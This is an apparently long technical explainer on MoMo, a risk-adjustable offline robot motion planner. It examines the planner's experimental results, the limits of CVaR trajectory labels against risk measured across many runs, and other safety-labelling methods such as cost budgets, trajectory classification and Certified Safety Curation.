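Engineers can keep the dial and give it a stable meaning by fixing the two ends of its scale once, in raw cost, and using them for all later datasets. They should also store those two numbers with the trained planner, so that anyone can convert a setting back into an approximate distance.

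## Do plans follow the labels in experiments?

In all six environments that Syed and colleagues tested, raising the setting Δ generally produced riskier plans. The response was usually smoother than with competing methods, though some of those methods did better on particular measures. Syed and colleagues used only one kind of label in each environment, so the tests can't show whether CVaR labels work better than simpler ones.

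### The competing planners

MoMo had four competitors. One was the original planner by Eysenbach and colleagues, which has no safety setting and so returns the same plan for every user. The other three add Δ to the list of numbers describing each state, a technique called *state augmentation*. They differ in how they turn that longer list into a representation:

- The contrastive baseline uses the training method of Eysenbach and colleagues.
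- The PCA baseline uses principal component analysis, which compresses the list into a few weighted sums.
- The VIP baseline uses representations in which distance reflects how long it takes to get from one state to another.

State augmentation lets a network match states by their labels instead of learning routes, and it makes plans harder to turn back into positions. Each recorded state carries the label of its own run, so a cautious plan needs suitable states from cautious runs, a restriction that MoMo does not have.

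### How the plans were scored

Syed and colleagues score a plan by adding up the costs at its waypoints, of which there are 6 for the robot arm and 12 elsewhere. They repeat this for many pairs of start and goal at settings from 0 to 1, which gives a curve of average plan cost against Δ. Three measures describe the curve:

- **Spearman correlation** compares the order of the settings with the order of the costs. It is 1 if the cost rises at every step and −1 if it always falls.
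- **Cost difference** is the plan cost at Δ = 1 minus the plan cost at Δ = 0.
- **Roughness** adds up the bends in the curve and divides by the size of the cost difference. The bend at a setting is the cost just before it, minus twice the cost at it, plus the cost just after it. A straight line has a roughness of 0.

For example, suppose that five evenly spaced settings give average costs of 2, 3, 5, 4 and 9. Only the third and fourth are out of order, so the correlation is 0.9. The cost difference is 7. The bends are 1, −3 and 6, which add up to 10 if their signs are ignored, so the roughness is 10/7, or about 1.4. (The paper's definition doesn't mention signs, but bends in opposite directions would otherwise cancel.)

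A fourth measure, *waypoint error*, is how closely the plans match real routes. Eysenbach and colleagues give a planner the first and last states of a recorded run it hasn't trained on, then calculate the squared distance between the planner's waypoints and the states the robot actually passed through. Syed and colleagues divide each method's error by the label-free planner's, so a value of 1 means the two are equally accurate.

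### What the tests found

The table compares MoMo with the best of the three augmented baselines on each measure:

| Environment | Correlation, MoMo | Best baseline | Cost difference, MoMo | Best baseline | Roughness, MoMo | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, four obstacles | 0.99 | 0.77 (contrastive) | 9.37 | 4.94 (contrastive) | 1.32 | 2.70 (PCA) |
| Point, smoothly varying cost | 0.99 | 0.85 (contrastive) | 2.36 | 1.34 (contrastive) | 0.78 | 2.78 (PCA) |
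| Point, apartment | 0.91 | 0.96 (contrastive) | 7.29 | 15.71 (contrastive) | 1.42 | 0.88 (VIP) |
| Drone | 0.87 | 0.80 (VIP) | 3.42 | 7.21 (contrastive) | 3.08 | 1.27 (VIP) |
| Ant, apartment | 0.82 | 0.87 (VIP) | 3.82 | 3.49 (contrastive) | 1.64 | 4.76 (VIP) |
| Robot arm | 1.00 | 0.97 (PCA) | 0.92 | 1.90 (PCA) | 0.29 | 0.67 (PCA) |

MoMo does best on all three measures in the first two environments and has mixed results in the rest. No baseline does well in every environment. The PCA baseline comes close to MoMo on the robot arm, but its cost difference is almost zero in the other five environments because interpolating between weighted sums gives much the same straight line from start to goal at every setting.

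A smooth curve isn't always useful. The VIP baseline has the lowest roughness for the Point in the apartment, but its correlation there is −0.98, so users who asked for more caution would get riskier plans. (Syed and colleagues write that MoMo's curve is the smoothest in this environment, but VIP's roughness is lower in their own table.) VIP compares better with MoMo on the drone, where its curve is smoother than MoMo's and rises by almost as much, with only a slightly lower correlation.

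A large cost difference gives users a wider range to choose from, but it could also come from bold plans that collide with obstacles. The figures also can't be converted into distances. The contrastive baseline's difference of 15.71 over 12 waypoints is more than 1 per waypoint, so the costs in that environment can't be on the 0-to-1 scale used in this report.

Waypoint error is the best evidence for MoMo over its competitors. MoMo's error was comparable to the label-free planner's in most environments, while the augmented baselines' errors reached 28.8 times the reference for the Point with four obstacles and 38.6 times for the Ant. These are squared errors, so the typical miss was about five or six times as far. The VIP baseline had a higher correlation on the Ant, but this is weak evidence in its favour because Syed and colleagues report that its waypoint error was much higher than the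 reference.

Matching the label-free planner is still a modest standard. Suppose that half the recorded robots passed 1 m to the left of a point and half passed 1 m to the right. A label-free planner that always chose the left would be 2 m off half the time, for an average squared error of 2 m². A planner that could predict the side from the labels would have no error. If the labels revealed a lot about the route, MoMo should be able to beat the label-free planner clearly.

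Syed and colleagues also examined how the setting changes MoMo's representations in the four-obstacle environment. For a sample of states, they found each state's nearest neighbours at different settings and counted how many stayed the same. The overlap fell gradually as the settings moved apart, reaching about 40% between settings 0 and 1. This fits the smooth change in the plans and suggests that the planner isn't just switching between a few stored behaviours.

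### How far to trust the correlations

The correlation can be high even if plans don't follow the label over part of its range. Syed and colleagues call the responses of the drone and the Ant monotonic, but a curve that rose at every step would have a correlation of exactly 1, not 0.87 or 0.82. Suppose an engineer tests 11 settings from 0 to 1, and the cost rises with each setting up to 0.9, then drops at 1 to between its values at 0.3 and 0.4. The correlation is still 0.81, although a user who asked for the boldest plan would get a fairly cautious one.

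The correlations also describe averages over many journeys. Syed and colleagues argue that individual plans respond too, because costs vary between journeys about as much as they do for the label-free planner. But much of that variation probably reflects the journeys themselves, some of which have more obstacles. If 60 of 100 plans became riskier by 3 units between Δ = 0 and Δ = 1, and the other 40 became safer by 1, the average would still rise by 1.4. The share of journeys on which the cost rises would be a more direct measure.

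Small gaps between methods may be noise, since the table of results has no confidence intervals. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) shows that a small lead can disappear. In one configuration, its planner broke the safety limit in 21% of episodes, compared with 25% for each of two rivals, but the confidence intervals for both differences included zero. Across six trained models, the differences shrank to −0.1 and +0.7 percentage points.

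Another weakness is that plan cost doesn't measure what the labels measure. Plan cost is a sum over waypoints, and every plan has 12, so it is always 12 times the mean, which Syed and colleagues rejected as a summary for labels. Trajectories A and B from the earlier example have CVaRs of 0.4 and 0.8, but a plan that followed either one with evenly spaced waypoints would have the same expected cost, 12 × 0.12 = 1.44. The correlations therefore show that a higher label leads to more exposure on average, but not that it leads to closer approaches.

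Waypoints can also miss a close approach. Twelve waypoints divide a 200-step run into stretches of about 15 steps, long enough for a robot to clip the corner of a table between two safe ones.

Testing this would require a robot to follow the plans. Eysenbach and colleagues ran such a test in a maze, with their label-free planner and a simple controller. On the hardest goals, following the planned waypoints raised the success rate from 18% to 84%. Syed and colleagues say standard policies can follow MoMo's waypoints, but report no success or collision rates for robots doing so.

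### The robot arm and its different label

The robot arm had the highest correlation, and it was the only environment without CVaR labels. Its labels used the arm's greatest height instead. MoMo therefore doesn't depend on CVaR, and engineers can use another label that suits their task.

The result doesn't mean that a maximum is a better label than CVaR, because the task also differs from the others. The runs average only 27 steps, and the arm carries its cube either over or through one main obstacle, the divider. The plan cost is based mainly on height above the divider, so it is unusually close to what the label measures. The PCA baseline's correlation of 0.97 also suggests this is an easy test.

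### Comparisons nobody has made

Syed and colleagues don't compare CVaR labels with mean or maximum labels, test values of α other than 0.9, or ask people whether the plans look cautious or bold. No one appears to have published an independent replication of MoMo by autumn 2026. Research on this kind of planning has continued, but it doesn't necessarily address safety. For example, *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (2026) adds a way to choose the number of waypoints for each journey, and its planner takes only a state and a goal as inputs.

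Mean labels may do nearly as well on the existing datasets, because each has only three or four risk levels. Almost any sensible summary of the costs should separate a very cautious level from a very bold one.

Related experiments also suggest that the tail may matter less than expected. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, trained simulated robots to move fast without breaking a speed limit too often. Their method penalises an action by the average of the worst quarter of its predicted costs. They compared it with a version that uses the average of all the predicted costs. Both versions kept the worst tenth of runs within the safety budget on two tasks, in all three training runs for each. The version that averages all the costs earned more reward on one of the tasks. These experiments concern penalties during training, not labels, and the tail consists of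 whole runs instead of steps.

In practice, mean cost and CVaR often lead to the same safety label. *BCPPO* (2026) reports on 175 policies trained with several safe-learning methods. For 18 of them, the mean cost was within the safety budget but the CVaR across runs exceeded it. CVaR is never lower than the mean, so the other 157 must have been within budget on both measures or over it on both. A comparison of labels on ordinary data could likewise consist mostly of cases where the choice of label makes no difference.

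Varying the level would be easier than varying the type of label. *SafeMIL* (2025), a method for learning safe behaviour from recorded examples of unsafe behaviour, reports costs for the worst 50%, 30%, 20% and 10% of outcomes and finds consistent results. A similar check would show whether MoMo's plans depend on the level of 0.9.

### A test of the tail

An engineer could isolate the benefit of labelling by the tail by training the same planner on the same runs and changing only the labels. Six sets of labels would be enough: exact CVaR at α = 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, the mean, the maximum, and CVaR labels shuffled at random between runs. The shuffled labels would show how much the plans vary with Δ by chance. Training the planner five times per set in each of the three environments with ordinary obstacles would make 90 training runs. At about two hours each, they would take about seven and a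 half days on a graphics card like the one Syed and colleagues used.

The choice of data matters more than the number of training runs. The argument for CVaR is that open floor dilutes the mean, so the test needs two versions of each dataset. In one, every trajectory has a similar share of open floor. In the other, some trajectories start much further from the obstacles, regardless of whether the robot is cautious or bold. If the argument is right, CVaR should do about as well as the mean on the first version and better on the second. The close approaches must still fill the tail, or open floor will dilute CVaR too.

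The measure of success shouldn't favour any of the labels. Average waypoint cost favours the mean label, and minimum clearance favours the maximum label. A fairer test would record collisions and travel time while a controller follows each plan. Because a setting of 0.5 means something different under each label, the engineer should compare collision rates between plans that take equally long. People could also watch pairs of runs and judge which robot was more cautious.

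Collisions may be rare, so this part needs many runs. With about 1,100 runs per label, a test at the usual 5% significance level has an 80% chance of distinguishing a collision rate of 2% from one of 4%. If the mean matched CVaR even on the data with uneven amounts of open floor, engineers could use the mean and would not have to choose a level α.

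## Does one trajectory's score measure the risk of the policy behind it?

A trajectory's score measures how exposed the robot was during one run, not the risk of the policy, which depends on everything that could happen when a robot follows it. A robot can take a dangerous route and still get a low score if nothing goes wrong on that run.

Suppose policies P and Q send a robot along different routes through a building. P's route passes a door that is usually shut. In 95 runs out of 100, nobody opens it and the run scores 0.2. In the other five, someone opens it, and the robot spends long enough pressed against the door to score 1.0. Q's route has no door but is slightly narrower, so every run scores 0.3.

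| | Policy P | Policy Q |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| CVaR of the scores across runs, α = 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Of the worst ten of P's 100 runs, five score 1.0 and five score 0.2, for an average of 0.6. By this measure P is twice as risky as Q, yet 95% of P's runs would get a safer label than any of Q's. Averaging the scores over many runs would also rank P as safer, because P's average is lower than Q's.

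The table applies CVaR across whole runs, but each score in it is already a CVaR over the steps of one run. These *across-run* and *within-run* measures can give different results because the within-run score contains no information about runs that turned out differently.

The level also matters across runs. P and Q tie when the tail is the worst 40% of runs, and P counts as riskier only when the tail is smaller. A user who could tolerate an occasional collision might reasonably prefer P, but a hospital probably could not tolerate one.

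### What the tail is made of

Most research on risk-averse learning measures the tail of the cost distribution across runs. In *RAIL*, Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017) studied simulated robots that learn by imitating an expert. They compared the costs of 250 trajectories from the expert and from a learner trained with a standard method, and found that very costly runs were more common for the learner. They therefore added a training penalty based on the CVaR of a run's total cost, with later steps counting for less. At α = 0.9, the penalty depends on the costliest tenth of the learner's runs. They report that it lowered the tail risk of the learned policies.

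*Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) also takes the tail over whole runs, but defines it as the runs with the lowest total reward. The usual training method learns only from those runs, so with a 5% tail it discards 95% of its data. Mead and colleagues keep every run and cap the total reward of the better ones. They prove that the policy with the best average capped reward also has the best CVaR, provided that the cap equals the VaR of the best policy.

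A run's total cost can be low even if it includes a brief disaster. *On Optimizing the Conditional Value-at-Risk of a Maximum Cost* (Chapman, Fauß and Smith, 2021) therefore gives each run the cost of its worst moment, then averages that cost over the worst share of runs. Its example is a stormwater system, where the highest water level matters more than the sum of the levels over time. A robot that must not hit anything hard presents a similar problem.

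Chapman, Fauß and Smith contrast their measure with earlier work that limits the CVaR at each moment separately. Suppose a run has ten moments, each with a 5% chance of a violation of size 1. The same 5% of runs might have violations at all ten moments, or a different 5% might have one each time, so that half of all runs contain a violation. At α = 0.9, the CVaR at each moment is 0.5 in both cases. The CVaR of a run's largest violation is 0.5 in the first case and 1.0 in the second.

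Hakobyan and Yang limit the CVaR at each future time separately. They take the tail over the positions a moving obstacle might occupy at that time, and the loss is how far the robot would overlap with it. If the robot has a 95% chance of being clear and a 5% chance of overlapping by 0.4 m, the CVaR at α = 0.9 is 0.2 m. The predicted positions may be wrong, for instance when a car turns abruptly, so the controller keeps the CVaR within its limit for every distribution close enough to the predicted one. In simulated racing, this kept the car safe despite moderate prediction errors, but a version without the extra margin did not.

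The same name therefore covers several quantities:

| Source | What gets a cost | What makes up the tail |
|---|---|---|
| Syed and colleagues | One time step | The worst steps of one finished run |
| Santara and colleagues | The total cost of a run | The worst runs of a policy |
| Mead and colleagues | The total reward of a run | The worst runs of a policy |
| Chapman, Fauß and Smith | The worst moment of a run | The worst runs of a policy |
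| Hakobyan and Yang | The overlap at one moment | The worst possible obstacle positions |

Only Syed and colleagues' version can be computed from a single log without a model of what else might have happened.

### The precedents for MoMo's label

Syed and colleagues support their choice of a tail measure by citing two earlier works on risk-conditioned planning, *RAIL* and *Risk Conditioned Neural Motion Planning* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2021). They say these works treat tail risk as "a natural conditioning signal", meaning an input that guides a planner's behaviour.

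*RAIL* uses CVaR, but applies it across runs. An engineer fixes the CVaR level before training, and users can't adjust it afterwards, so they all get the same policy. Syed and colleagues list *RAIL* elsewhere in their paper among methods with fixed risk specifications.

Huang and colleagues' planner lets a user vary the risk. Its risk critic is a network that estimates the risk of carrying out a plan, and this estimate is added to the objective that the policy is trained to minimize. The critic estimates risk before the plan is carried out, whereas MoMo's label describes a completed run.

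*RAIL* is a precedent for measuring the tail, and Huang and colleagues' planner is a precedent for letting users choose a level of risk. Neither supports summarising a finished run by its worst steps. Syed and colleagues justify that choice with their own argument that steps across open floor dilute the effect of dangerous steps on the score.

### Luck in the labels

When a planner is trained on within-run labels, lucky runs can count as cautious ones. Suppose a dataset contains 100 runs each from P and Q, all between the same two points. After rescaling, P's 95 uneventful runs have a label of 0, its five bad runs have 1, and all of Q's runs have 0.125. A user who asks for either the most cautious plan or the boldest gets P's route, which goes past the door. The planner returns Q's route, which has no door, only when the requested label is near 0.125.

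More data would not solve this. With a million runs from each policy, every run labelled 0 would still come from P, because the label depends on how each run turned out.

The same failure is well known in policies trained on outcomes, which learn from old runs to predict the action taken in each state, given the total reward the run went on to earn. The user then asks for a high reward and hopes to get the actions that produce it. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster et al., 2022) shows that this method fails to learn the best policy in tasks where chance affects the outcome.

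A betting game that Mead and colleagues use as a test shows why one trajectory's score does not measure the risk of the policy behind it. The player starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning the amount staked. Betting everything every time gives the highest average result, but it turns the 16 tokens into 1,024 in only 26% of games and loses them all in the other 74%. No other way of playing can reach 1,024, so a policy trained on records of the game and asked for that total would bet everything and go broke about three times in four.

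To avoid training on luck, Paster and colleagues' method, ESPER, uses a neural network to find features of a trajectory that are independent of chance events. It then estimates the average reward given those features and trains the policy on this estimate instead of the reward the run happened to earn. ESPER was optimal or nearly so in their tests, which all involved chance.

Safety labels could follow the same principle. An engineer could group runs by route and speed, calculate the across-run CVaR of each group's scores, and assign that number to every run in the group. All of P's runs would then have a raw score of 0.6 and all of Q's would have 0.3, so a request for caution would lead to Q's route. The engineer must group runs by what the robot chose to do, not by what happened to it. Putting the runs in which the robot hit the door into a separate group would bring back the original error.

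Luck probably has little effect in Syed and colleagues' datasets. The costs depend on things that don't move, such as walls, a divider and the safe column that the drone circles, so chance enters mainly through how the robot follows its route. A log from a busy hospital corridor would be a harder case, because people's movements would also affect the score.

### Why near misses depend less on luck

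One reply to this objection is that proximity costs depend much less on luck than collisions do. A robot that often passes close to obstacles will do so in nearly every run, even if it hits something only once in a few hundred runs.

Suppose a robot aims to pass a table at 0.5 m under a bold policy and at 1 m under a cautious one. Its closest distance in each run is normally distributed around the target, with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. Under the bold policy, the robot hits the table in about 0.6% of runs but comes within 0.25 m in about 11%.

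If we compare one run from each policy, a collision flag is zero for both runs more than 99% of the time, so it almost never distinguishes them. A score based on the closest distance ranks the bold run as riskier about 96% of the time, so in this case a single log is good evidence about the policy.

The reply works here because a collision is an extreme version of an ordinary steering error, so the small errors, which are common, can be used to estimate how likely the large ones are. It doesn't work for P, where a collision has a separate cause, someone opening the door. The robot's usual clearance of about 1.6 m can't be used to estimate how often that happens. How well within-run scores indicate a policy's risk therefore depends mostly on whether its accidents come from imprecision or from surprises.

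Changing the per-step cost could help with surprises. Following Hakobyan and Yang, an engineer could estimate where each obstacle might have been at each step and use the CVaR of the resulting costs, rather than relying only on the recorded distance. If each step beside the door had a 5% chance of costing 1.0 and otherwise cost 0.2, its CVaR at α = 0.9 would be 0.6. Every run of P would then score 0.6, whether or not anyone opened the door. However, the label's accuracy would depend on the estimate of that 5%, and a few logs could easily contain no example of the door opening.

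### Testing a policy over many runs

Engineers who can run a policy repeatedly don't need to infer its risk from one trajectory. *SafeMIL* uses CVaR to test policies after training. It runs each policy 50 times and averages the total cost of the worst 20%, or ten runs. It then subtracts the cost of a reference policy trained with full information about rewards and costs. A result near zero means that the new policy's worst runs cost, on average, about as much as a typical run of the reference policy.

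This kind of test needs enough runs to include rare events. Ten runs of P would include no bad run 60% of the time, and 50 runs would include none 8% of the time. It takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Even then, the estimate is rough. At α = 0.9, the tail of a 50-run test has five runs. The true CVaR of P is 0.6, but the estimate is 0.36 if one of those five runs is bad and 0.84 if four are. A test of this size would usually show that P is riskier than Q but not by how much. *SafeMIL* repeats its training with five random seeds and reports confidence intervals, which helps readers see this uncertainty.

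A test in which a robot follows MoMo's plans could use the same measure, comparing the worst tenth of runs at each setting. Syed and colleagues could also use their existing data to check how much the labels depend on chance. If labels varied widely among runs with the same start, goal and risk level, that would mean chance has a large effect.

### When one long run is enough

Measuring risk within one run and across many runs can give the same result if a robot keeps working indefinitely. Xia and Glynn define a *long-run CVaR* for this case. The cost at each step is uncertain because the robot could be in many different states, so each step has its own cost distribution and CVaR. The long-run CVaR is the average of these CVaRs over an endless run.

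Xia and Glynn argue that most researchers consider only the accumulated cost at the end, while people also care about what happens along the way. Their example is an investor who can't tolerate large swings in value even if the final return is steady. The reason for scoring the steps of a robot's run is similar, since a run can end safely and still be unacceptably reckless along the way.

One long run can approximate the risk of the whole policy if the system is *ergodic*, which Xia and Glynn assume for every policy they consider. In an ergodic system, the effect of the starting point fades and the robot's states settle into a steady distribution. The share of time that one long run spends at each cost then approaches the probability of that cost. Sorting the steps of a long enough log by cost and averaging the worst tenth therefore approximates the policy's long-run CVaR.

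A cleaning robot that circles the same building for months might come close to this, but a journey from a start to a goal does not. The journey may last only 200 steps, its starting point affects much of what happens, and it ends before rare events have had a chance to occur.

Some long runs don't measure the policy's risk either. Suppose a robot has a 5% chance of falling down a stairwell in its first hour, and is safe from then on if it doesn't fall. Its log will eventually consist almost entirely of normal work or almost entirely of lying at the bottom of the stairs, and a longer recording won't show the other outcome.

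Even in an ergodic system, the long-run CVaR describes steps and not journeys. Suppose a robot follows P's route over and over, and each lap has 100 steps. Ten of them cost 0.2 on a normal lap and 1.0 on a bad one, and the rest cost nothing. In the long run, 0.5% of all steps cost 1.0 and 9.5% cost 0.2. A robot that repeats Q's route has ten steps at 0.3 on every lap. The results are:

| Tail | Policy P | Policy Q |
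|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% of all steps | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Worst 1% of all steps | 0.60 | 0.30 |

At the usual α of 0.9, P still looks safer, although the log now contains every kind of event in the right proportion. The bad steps are too small a share of the total to affect the average much. Raising α to 0.99 gives 0.6, the same figure as the across-run measure, because the worst tenth of the steps in the worst tenth of the laps makes up 1% of all steps. An engineer therefore needs a much higher α to capture the risk of rare bad laps in a long log than to score single journeys.

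Rojas and Lee (2024), in *Burning RED*, describe the same division in reinforcement learning more generally. CVaR applies to the sum of rewards when the aim is to maximise that sum over a run, usually with later rewards counting for less. It applies to the reward of a single step when the aim is to maximise the average reward per step over an endless run. MoMo's score uses single steps, as in the endless case, but its runs are short.

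### Why a policy is harder to optimise than a run is to score

Choosing actions to keep an across-run CVaR low is difficult because the plan that is best at the start may no longer be best partway through. This is called *time inconsistency*.

Suppose a robot has a 10% chance of finding its corridor blocked by a crowd. If the corridor is clear, the journey costs nothing. If there is a crowd, the robot can wait, at a certain cost of 5, or squeeze past, which costs nothing 80% of the time and 20 the rest of the time. At α = 0.9, the CVaR of each plan is:

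| Plan on meeting a crowd | CVaR before setting out | CVaR on reaching the crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 5 | 5 |
| Squeeze past | 4 | 20 |

Before the robot sets out, the worst tenth of outcomes is exactly the set of journeys with a crowd, so CVaR averages everything that might happen on those journeys. Squeezing past has an average cost of 4, which is lower than the cost of waiting. Once the robot reaches the crowd, the worst tenth is a tenth of what can still happen, and squeezing past has a cost of 20 in all of those cases, so a robot that recalculated then would abandon its original plan to squeeze past.

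Standard planning methods rely on this not happening. *Dynamic programming* works backwards from the goal and finds the best action in each state, assuming that this action is also part of the best overall plan. That assumption holds for the average cost but generally not for CVaR.

*Risk-sensitive safety analysis using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Chapman, Bonalli and colleagues, 2021) describes two responses. The robot can commit to its original plan without ever revising it, or it can treat the problem as a game against its future self. A committed plan is the best one only when judged from the start, though it can still work well later, especially over short periods. In the example, the committed robot squeezes past the crowd even though a plan made at that point would have it wait.

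To find such a plan, the robot usually has to remember more than its current position. Mead and colleagues add the reward collected so far to each state, because whether a run ends up in the tail depends on how it has gone already. For a cost based on the worst moment, Chapman, Fauß and Smith track the highest cost so far. The extra information makes the problem larger and slower to solve.

Another option is to use a different measure, *dynamic CVaR*, which applies the tail average again at every step to the risk that remains. In the example it always favours waiting, so the robot never changes its plan. But Mead and colleagues note that it is hard to interpret and can produce behaviour that is too cautious or too optimistic. Repeating the average compounds the pessimism, because taking the worst tenth at each of three steps concentrates on outcomes with a probability of about one in a thousand.

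The endless case is easier in one respect, because minimising the long-run CVaR with a fixed threshold amounts to minimising an ordinary average. Rojas and Lee's method estimates the threshold while it learns the policy, so it doesn't need the larger state or a separate problem for each possible threshold.

Scoring a finished run involves none of this, because all the costs are known, no decisions remain, and the threshold comes from the sorted list of costs. Syed and colleagues can therefore label tens of thousands of trajectories with a simple calculation.

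The difficulty would return if an engineer programmed a robot to minimise its own score as it moved. Suppose a robot on a 100-step journey has already taken ten steps at a cost of 0.8 each. Its score is 0.8, and another 30 steps at the same cost would not change it, because the first ten already fill the tail. The robot would therefore have no reason to keep away from the next table. It would also need to remember its earlier costs, so two robots in the same place with the same goal could behave differently. MoMo avoids the problem by using the score only as a label.

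## What other safety labels can offline trajectories carry?

Engineers can also label a trajectory with its total cost, a yes-or-no judgment of whether it was safe, or a person's judgment of whether it was safer than another trajectory. The CVaR label needs a cost for every step, which is easy to calculate from distances to walls but hard to define when the danger is a spilled drink or a frightened child. Some of the alternatives need much less information, but most are also less informative about how dangerous the trajectory was.

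### Total cost against a budget

A trajectory can also be labelled with its total cost, summed over every step rather than averaged over the worst ones. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) train a policy on these totals in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The policy works like the outcome-trained policies in the previous section, except that its input at each step includes both the reward and the cost still to come.

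After training, a user who wants a reward of 80 with a cost of at most 10 enters both numbers. After each step, the program subtracts that step's reward and cost from those numbers, so if the first step has a cost of 1, the remaining cost limit is 9. *CORMA* (2026), a paper on policies with several constraints, describes this as the traditional version of the method.

The subtraction makes each state's label reflect only what lies ahead, so a robot that has already passed the table has a low label. In MoMo, every state has the label of its whole run, even after the risky part is over. Subtraction doesn't work for CVaR, because whether a step belongs to the tail depends on the rest of the run.

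The drawback is that trajectories with equal totals get equal labels, however the cost is spread. Trajectories A, B and C all have a total of 12, although the robot spent far longer very close to an obstacle in B. The datasets that Liu and colleagues use record even less detail, only whether each step breaks a rule, such as a speed limit. If a violation meant a cost above 0.5, the totals for A, B and C would be 0, 15 and 1. B would then be identified as the riskiest, but a step with a cost of 0.51 would count as much as a collision.

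The total distinguishes some runs that have the same CVaR label. In the earlier clumsy-driver example, the clumsy run and the direct route had the same label, but the costs of their closest stretches add up to 24 for the clumsy run and 6.4 for the direct route, so a budget of 10 would admit only the direct route.

A user who specifies both a reward and a cost limit can ask for an impossible combination. Suppose the best recorded run with a cost of at most 10 earned a reward of 70. If a user asks for a reward of 80 within that limit, the policy might earn less or might exceed the limit. Liu and colleagues copy the best run within the limit and label the copy with the impossible request, so that the policy learns to stay within the limit and earn less reward than requested. Averaged over five simulated tasks, the cost was 1.54 times the limit without this relabelling and 0.72 times the limit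 with it.

The same method might help MoMo in the narrow corridor, where the most cautious run had a label of 0.77. An engineer could add copies of that run with labels from 0 to 0.77, so that a user who asked for caution would get a route down the middle. The engineer would have to know that no safer crossing exists.

Even when a label has many levels, whether the policy responds to the target cost a user sets depends on the task. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the actual cost rose with the target and stayed below it. Haroon and Fleming tried the same method on eight navigation tasks in which a robot has to reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. The actual cost exceeded the budget at every target they set, even when the target was a fifth of the budget, and it barely changed with the target.

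### Safe or unsafe

A budget can also divide the runs into two groups. Gong, Kumar and Varakantham (2025), in *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification*, sort a dataset into desirable and undesirable runs. Every run over the budget is undesirable. They rank the others by reward, then label a chosen share at the top desirable and a chosen share at the bottom undesirable.

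Each run also has a training weight. For desirable runs, the weight rises with reward from 0.5 to 1, and for low-reward safe runs, it falls from 1 to 0.5 as reward increases. Every over-budget run has a weight of 1, so with a budget of 40, a run with a cost of 41 counts as much as one with a cost of 400.

The policy learns from both groups at once. Apart from a constant factor, the score of a run is

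score = Σ γᵗ × log( π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ | sₜ) )

where π is the policy, π_ref is a policy trained to imitate the whole dataset, sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and γ gives later steps less weight. A logistic function turns the score into the probability that the run is desirable. For example, if π is twice as likely as π_ref to take each of three recorded actions, the ratios multiply to 8, and the probability is 8/9 when γ = 1. Training raises this probability for desirable runs and lowers it for undesirable ones, which makes the policy favour the actions in desirable runs.

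Gong and colleagues tested the method on 38 simulated tasks from three collections. Its average cost was 0.92, 0.52 and 0.55 times the budget, respectively, compared with 1.06, 1.04 and 0.80 for the constrained decision transformer. However, users can't change the budget without sorting the data and training the policy again. The label also mixes safety with efficiency, so a very slow, careful run can end up in the same group as a collision.

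People can provide yes-or-no safety labels without a cost function. In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) train policies on short trajectory segments, each labelled safe or unsafe. Separate comparisons show which segments performed the task better. The safety part of the training pushes the scores of safe segments above the average over all segments and the scores of unsafe ones below it.

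Short segments can work poorly with a simpler method, though. When Haroon and Fleming trained policies to imitate only safe segments, the policies stayed within budget on 2 of 15 tasks, compared with 12 when they imitated only whole runs that were within budget. Giving more weight to safer individual steps also failed, even with exact costs. They explain that avoiding a hazard takes several actions in a row, which step-by-step weighting breaks up. Their results support giving one label to a whole run, as MoMo does.

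### Certified Safety Curation

Even a yes-or-no label is a lot of work if someone has to judge tens of thousands of runs. Certified Safety Curation, the method that Haroon and Fleming propose, needs such judgements for only 200 runs, along with comparisons of short clips. It has five steps:

1. A network learns a value for every state, so that the safer of two clips tends to have the higher total value.
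2. Each run gets a score, which is the average value of its states.
3. A labeller checks 200 randomly chosen runs and records whether each one went over budget.
4. A statistical test uses these 200 labels to decide how many of the top-scoring runs to keep.
5. A policy learns by imitating the runs that remain.

In the main setting, the method guarantees at most a 10% chance of certifying a selection in which more than 25% of the runs are over budget. This probability is over the random choice of the 200 runs. The guarantee holds however poor the scores are, because poor scores only make the method less likely to certify anything.

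The test begins with the top-scoring 15% of the dataset, which will contain about 30 of the 200 labelled runs. If slightly more than a quarter of this group were unsafe, a sample of 30 would include four or fewer unsafe runs a little less than 10% of the time. The group therefore passes with up to four unsafe runs in the sample and fails with five. (The exact calculation uses the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement from a finite collection.)

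After a pass, the method tests a larger group that includes lower-scoring runs. It stops at the first failure or when the group reaches the top 70% of the dataset, and certifies the last group that passed. If the first group fails, the method certifies nothing and returns a conservative selection marked as uncertified.

The method has at most a 10% chance of certifying a selection that breaks the limit. This doesn't mean that a certified selection has a 90% chance of meeting the limit, because when certificates are rare, most of them can be wrong. In one task, the method certified a selection in fewer than 1% of repeated draws, and all of those certificates were wrong. Haroon and Fleming therefore also estimate how often the method would certify. If it would certify in half of all draws, the chance that a given certificate is wrong is at most 10%/50%, or 20%. In their checks, the method issued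 wrong certificates in at most 7.8% of draws, which is within the 10% guarantee.

The trained policies stayed within budget on 12 of the 15 tasks, but the method issued certificates on only four. Imitating every run within the budget, which requires a label for each run, also succeeded on 12. A classifier trained on the 200 labels alone succeeded on 11. The clip comparisons therefore do little to improve the choice of runs, but they leave the 200 labels free for the test. All the judgements came from the benchmark's own cost function, so the experiments don't show how the method works with human labellers.

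The guarantee covers the training data but not the policy. For a simulated swimming robot, 14.5% of the selected runs were over budget, within the 25% limit, but the policy's average cost was 58.9 against a budget of 20.

Selection can also help other methods. Haroon and Fleming retrained the constrained decision transformer on certified selections from the four tasks, and it stayed within budget in all 36 training runs. When trained on all the data, it had been almost 50% over budget on the two navigation tasks. Engineers could likewise prepare data for MoMo by first discarding trajectories that break a hard limit and then labelling the rest by CVaR. MoMo's boldest setting would then be based only on trajectories within that limit.

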